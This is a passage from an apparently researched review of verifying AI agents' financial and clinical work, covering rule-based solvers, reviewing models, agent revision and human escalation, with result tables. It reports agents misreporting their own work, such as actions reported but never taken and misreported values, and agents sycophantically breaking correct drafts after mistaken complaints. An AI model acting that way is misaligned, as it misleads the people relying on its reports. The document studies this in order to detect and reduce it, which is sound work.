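Where an authoritative formula exists, the system tests whether the reported value agrees with it. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the inputs, f the formula and v the value that the agent reported. The test is

(xᵢ = filedᵢ for every i) ∧ (v̂ = f(x₁, …, xₙ)) ∧ (|v̂ − v| ≤ τ),

where ∧ means "and". In words, each input must equal the value in the company's filing, the formula applied to those inputs gives the expected value v̂, and the reported value must lie within a tolerance τ of it. The tolerance is 0.01% of the larger of the expected and reported values, with a minimum of 0.0001. A program called Z3 checks whether all the conditions can hold at once and, if they can't, identifies a set that conflicts.

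Guan and colleagues illustrate this with a question about Texas Instruments' total current assets in fiscal 2025. A model answered $8,946 million, which is the sum of cash, short-term investments, receivables and prepaid expenses:

3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102 = 8,946.

The figures came from the filing, the period was right and the addition was correct, so every other check passed. But the company's list of the total's components included a fifth item, inventory of $4,804 million. The expected value was therefore $13,750 million, with a tolerance of $1.375 million, so the system rejected the answer.

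The Cisco accounts in Panda's test had the opposite problem, since missing items made a correct total look wrong.

### Results on agents' answers

FinVerify and the plain reviewing model judged the same 357 answers, of which 190 were wrong:

| | Plain reviewing model | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 | 21 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 69 | 135 |
| Wrong answers left undecided | 1 | 34 |
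| Correct answers accepted | 155 | 69 |
| Correct answers rejected | 12 | 65 |
| Correct answers left undecided | 0 | 33 |

Compared with the plain model, FinVerify raised accepted-claim precision from 56% to 77%, but it accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers. Recall rose from 36% to 71% and the false alarm rate from 7% to 39%, so the gap between them grew only from 29 to 32 percentage points. On these answers, FinVerify was much stricter but only slightly better at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

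Requiring an answer to pass every check increases false alarms. If five checks each wrongly block 5% of correct answers independently, together they block about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵). This may explain some of FinVerify's false alarms, but Guan and colleagues did not analyse those in detail or measure what each check contributed.

FinVerify accepted 99 fewer wrong answers than the plain model but held back 86 more correct ones. Its strictness is therefore worthwhile if relying on a wrong answer is at least 0.87 times as bad as rechecking a correct one. If only 5% of answers were wrong, and each system still accepted wrong answers and held back correct ones at its current rates, relying on a wrong answer would have to be about 19 times as bad as rechecking a correct one.

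The comparison is also unfair to the plain model, which could not read the filing tables that FinVerify used. Some of FinVerify's higher recall may come from this extra evidence. The researchers also derived the system's categories of checks from the same 190 wrong answers, so results on new answers could be worse.

### Results with and without tagged filings

Guan and colleagues also tested both systems on four sets of shorter questions. Companies' tagged figures were available to FinVerify for the first two sets. For the other two, it had only a passage of text and a table:

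| Questions | Wrong answers accepted (plain model / FinVerify) | Correct answers rejected (plain model / FinVerify) | Undecided (FinVerify) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600) | 4 / 1 | 247 / 17 | 4 |
| FinanceBench (67) | 10 / 4 | 22 / 6 | 17 |
| FinQA (600) | 26 / 49 | 333 / 46 | 83 |
| TAT-QA (600) | 15 / 43 | 338 / 13 | 39 |

XBRLFiling's questions are about totals and subtotals in financial statements, such as Texas Instruments' current assets. Of the claims FinVerify accepted there, 99.8% were correct, compared with 98.4% for the plain model. The main difference was that the plain model rejected 247 of the 501 correct answers, while FinVerify rejected 17. The plain model again had less evidence, since it saw an excerpt with the answer removed while FinVerify could use the whole filing.

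On FinQA and TAT-QA, FinVerify accepted more wrong answers than the plain model. On TAT-QA, it accepted 43 wrong answers and rejected only 4. When the evidence is one passage and one table, the rules can confirm that a figure appears there and that the arithmetic is correct, but there is no filed list of components to compare the figure with. But FinVerify also rejected far fewer correct answers than the plain model on both sets.

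### Three related systems

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) introduced the test of filed values and formulas that FinVerify builds on. The VeriFin system replaces most figures that the language model extracts with the tagged values in the filing. On the same XBRLFiling answers, VeriFin accepted no wrong answers and rejected 46 correct ones, while FinVerify accepted one wrong answer and rejected 17 correct ones.

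Some of those rejections came from errors by the language model that prepares the solver's inputs. In one, the system compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with figures for fiscal 2026. In another, it treated property and equipment after depreciation as the amount before depreciation. The solver correctly detected a conflict in both cases, but it had been given the wrong figures to compare.

A stronger model narrows the difference between VeriFin and plain review. In the GPT-5.5 comparison on XBRLFiling, the plain reviewer made the right decision on 92.7% of answers and VeriFin on 93.8%. Only three of GPT-5.5's 600 answers were wrong, so these figures mostly measure how often each system accepts correct answers. On TAT-QA, the plain reviewer accepted 31 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers and VeriFin accepted none, though VeriFin left about a fifth of the questions undecided.

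*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses different checks for different kinds of claim. The system splits an answer into single claims and sorts them into six types, such as plain figures, comparisons and calculated values. It compares a plain figure with a table cell. For a calculated value such as a profit margin, it chooses one of 47 formula templates, finds the inputs and recalculates, allowing a difference of 0.5%. It also rewrites the claims it flags. Its recall fell to 71% on wrong figures within 5% of the true value.

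In *AUDITFLOW*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models add to a good set of rules. They collected 1,000 cases in which a company's tagged figures broke a reporting rule. A system had to identify both the reported value and the value the rule implied. The rules alone got 86.7% of cases right. Adding three agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised this to 87.7%, correcting 11 cases the rules had got wrong and introducing an error in one they had got right. With three of the six models tested, the agents did worse than the rules alone.

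The researchers also let agents report violations that the rules had missed. This table gives the share of 300 cases that each model got right:

| Model | Limited rules | Limited rules, with overrides | Expanded rules | Expanded rules, with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 84.3% | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 73.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.3% | 59.7% | 80.0% | 77.7% |

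Overrides helped the first two models when the rules had gaps, but expanding the rules helped more. For Qwen3.6-27B, overrides made the results worse both times. Every case contained a known violation, so the test does not show how many false alarms the overrides or the expanded rules would raise on correct filings. These are worth measuring because Panda's 30 checks found every error but also flagged every clean statement.

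### Rules and reviewing models on the same clinical errors

In FinVerify, the language model prepares inputs for the rules but takes no part in deciding the verdict. Ghafouri tested a different arrangement, in which a rule-based checker and reviewing models judged the same work separately. The checker had access to the full patient record and checked, for example, whether the agent had the right patient, looked up the required laboratory result and submitted every order it reported.

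The checker found 71% of the 416 injected errors, and a majority of the six reviewing models found 87%. Together they found 97%:

| Injected error | Cases | Rules | Majority of reviewing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order that contradicts a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
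| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported clinical value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 0% | 100% |

Combining the checker with the models works because they have different weaknesses. The models caught all the wrong codes, which the checker missed entirely, and the checker found every skipped step, including some that the models missed. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 4% of the errors (0.29 × 0.13), close to the 3% that both actually missed.

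For every type of error except misreported values, at least one method found all the cases. The dozen or so errors that both methods missed were therefore all misreported values, and they made up about a fifth of the errors of that type. This is a concern for financial work, where most of the job is copying figures from a source into a report.

The study does not measure how many false alarms the combination would raise. Original trajectories entered the test only if they passed the checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them. Of the agents' 1,260 unedited runs, about half failed the task and the checker flagged 25%. It flagged nine of the 587 runs that the benchmark's own grader had passed. In those nine, the agent correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision.

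### Revision by the agent

The simplest response to a flagged error is to send the reviewer's comment back to the agent and ask for a new version. The agent may fix the error, replace it with another, or leave it unchanged. If the flag was a false alarm, the agent may change something that was right.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, counted each of these outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same solutions without seeing the answers, and Gemini revised each solution that a reviewer rejected:

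| Reviewer | Rejected | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken | Wrong answers replaced by another wrong answer | Unchanged | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same Gemini model | 59 | 9 | 3 | 23 | 24 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 52 |

Gemini had the highest recall as a reviewer, 85%, but it also rejected 18 of its own 52 correct answers. This did little harm only because it kept most of those answers when revising. It changed three correct answers, all to wrong ones. The reviewer from another company caught fewer errors but rejected only one correct answer, and the final score was higher, 64 compared with 58. With only 100 problems, that difference could be chance.

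These outcomes combine into a simple formula. As before, p is the share of items that are wrong, R the reviewer's recall and F its false alarm rate. Let g be the share of flagged errors that the agent fixes, and d the share of wrongly flagged items that it breaks. Revision changes the share of correct items by

pRg − (1 − p)Fd.

The second term can easily outweigh the first when errors are rare. In the earlier example of investment memos, 1.3% of claims were wrong, and the reviewer had a recall of 79% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Even if the agent fixed every error the reviewer found, revision would add more errors than it removed once the agent broke more than about 21% of the correct claims it was asked to revise. With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, an agent that fixed every flagged error would remove more errors than it added, even if it broke every correct claim it was asked to revise.

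Agents can break more than half of the correct work they are given after mistaken criticism. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five Gemini models on 20 finished reports and calculations, each followed by a user's complaint. The complaint was mistaken in 15 cases and valid in the other five. Together, the models broke 41 of 75 passing drafts (54.7%) after a mistaken complaint and fixed 24 of 25 flawed drafts after a valid one.

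Bui then had the agents write down their main claims, the evidence for each and their confidence before they read the complaint. The agents also had a rule for using this record when they revised. For example, if a complaint was vague and the claim was well supported, they were to ask for details. The agents then broke only 9 of 75 passing drafts (12.0%) and still fixed 23 of 25 flawed ones. Writing the same record after reading the complaint helped much less, and the agents broke 34 passing drafts. Bui attributes this to the agents having already adopted the critic's view.

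The models differed widely. Without the record, Gemini 3.5 Flash broke all 15 of its passing drafts, while Gemini 4.0 Argon, the newest of the five, broke none. The complaints were mostly brief objections from a simulated user, whereas a reviewer that cites a particular table cell gives the agent something to check.

A record of early claims can also make a mistake harder to correct. In a separate finance test, smaller Gemini models often began with a wrong calculation and kept it despite a helpful hint from the user. The record is most useful when it refers to checks the agent actually carried out.

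A reviewer that lacks the right evidence can make the work worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model revise text that initially met 84% of its constraints. The revised text met 70% after feedback from a reviewer that could not see the task, 87% after a simple request to revise with no feedback, and 90% after an accurate list of the failures. The damage from the reviewer's feedback grew with each round, and was almost as great when the reviewer could see the user's request but not the constraints. A financial reviewer that cannot open the filings is in a similar position, although the researchers found no clear loss on arithmetic problems.

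Precise feedback seems to help with financial calculations. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 23.1% of rejected answers on XBRLFiling after a general request to try again. When VeriFin gave it a diagnosis listing the conflicting values and formula, it recovered 40.5% on the first attempt and 55.6% within three attempts. Hall and colleagues caution that the groups contained different answers, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

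Rewriting a claim using its source can still introduce errors. Guo and colleagues checked 300 claims that FinGround had rewritten and found that 4.1% contained a new error. In one, the correct figure for the rise in a company's operating margin was 1.1 percentage points. The original text gave 3.2 and the rewritten text gave 1.2. The new figure was much closer, but readers would probably trust it more because a checking system had supplied it. The share of answers with a new error rose from 4.1% when the system rewrote one claim to 14.3% when it rewrote three or more. When the system rewrote the whole answer in those cases, the share was 8.6%, but the samples were too small to be sure of an improvement.

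Some systems use the revised version even if the reviewer still objects. *Jetsons at the FinNLP-2025* (Rallabandi, Kohli and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental system from the investment company Fidelity that writes reports on companies' earnings calls. One version lets a reviewing model request changes for up to three rounds, then uses the last draft whether or not the reviewer approves it. Another has separate reviewers for financial accuracy, risk and persuasiveness. The researchers did not measure whether the revisions made the reports more accurate. A revision that makes a report more persuasive but no more accurate could make its remaining errors harder for the next reviewer to notice.

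These results suggest that the safest procedure is to revise only the flagged claim, keep the earlier version, and rerun every check on the new version, including those the earlier one passed. If the reviewer and the agent still disagree, a person should decide.

### Escalation to a person

Guan and colleagues intend FinVerify's flags to go to a human reviewer and do not treat its acceptance of a claim as an audit opinion. The system rejected 200 of the agents' answers and left 67 undecided, so a reviewer would have to check three-quarters of the answers, including 98 that were correct. On XBRLFiling, it would send the reviewer only 115 of 600.

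The information that comes with a flag affects how long a person takes to check it. In a four-week pilot by Guo and colleagues, 24 financial analysts asked FinGround 1,847 questions. They strongly preferred citations to a table cell over citations to a paragraph, because they could check a cell in seconds instead of minutes. They most valued explanations that put the conflicting figures side by side, such as $4.2 billion in the source and $4.8 billion in the answer. The analysts reported 27 errors that the system had missed, more than half of them in calculated values. The pilot had no control group, and its count of missed errors excludes any that the analysts also overlooked.

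Accountants' professional bodies expect a human reviewer to do more than decide on each flag. *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), advises accountants to treat an AI-built spreadsheet that forecasts a company's finances as a draft that needs close review. The reviewer should already know how to build such a spreadsheet and be ready to challenge the AI's work.

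A program can handle some of the items on the institute's checklist, such as finding hidden rows, links to other files and typed numbers inside formulas. Others require knowledge of the business. The reviewer should ask whether depreciation is reasonable, whether the forecast has a factory producing more than its capacity, and whether anyone has inserted a made-up figure to force the balance sheet to balance, since checking the accounting identity would not reveal it.

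ICAEW also warns against relying on the AI's own confirmation. Ian Schnoor, who heads the Financial Modeling Institute, describes how an AI tool gave him a wrong answer about links to external files and acknowledged the error once he pointed it out. The article suggests asking the question again in different words and comparing the results. This can expose inconsistent answers, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

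Human reviewers also lose some of their usual clues when they check an agent's work. Farrell (2026), in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, argues that AI output looks excellent everywhere, so the parts that need scrutiny are harder to find. A junior analyst who is unsure of a calculation might leave a note or an untidy worksheet, while an agent may present a guess and a verified figure in the same polished style. Expertise alone does not solve this, as the expert in the Amazon study passed nine answers that reviewing models later flagged.

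Guo and colleagues worry that analysts who come to trust a checking system will check less themselves, and they recommend regular spot checks. A small sample of accepted work can reveal a poor system. About 23% of the agents' answers that FinVerify accepted were wrong, so a random sample of 12 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Showing that a system is very reliable requires a much larger sample. If only 0.3% of accepted claims were wrong, a person would have to check about 1,000 to have the same chance of finding an error.
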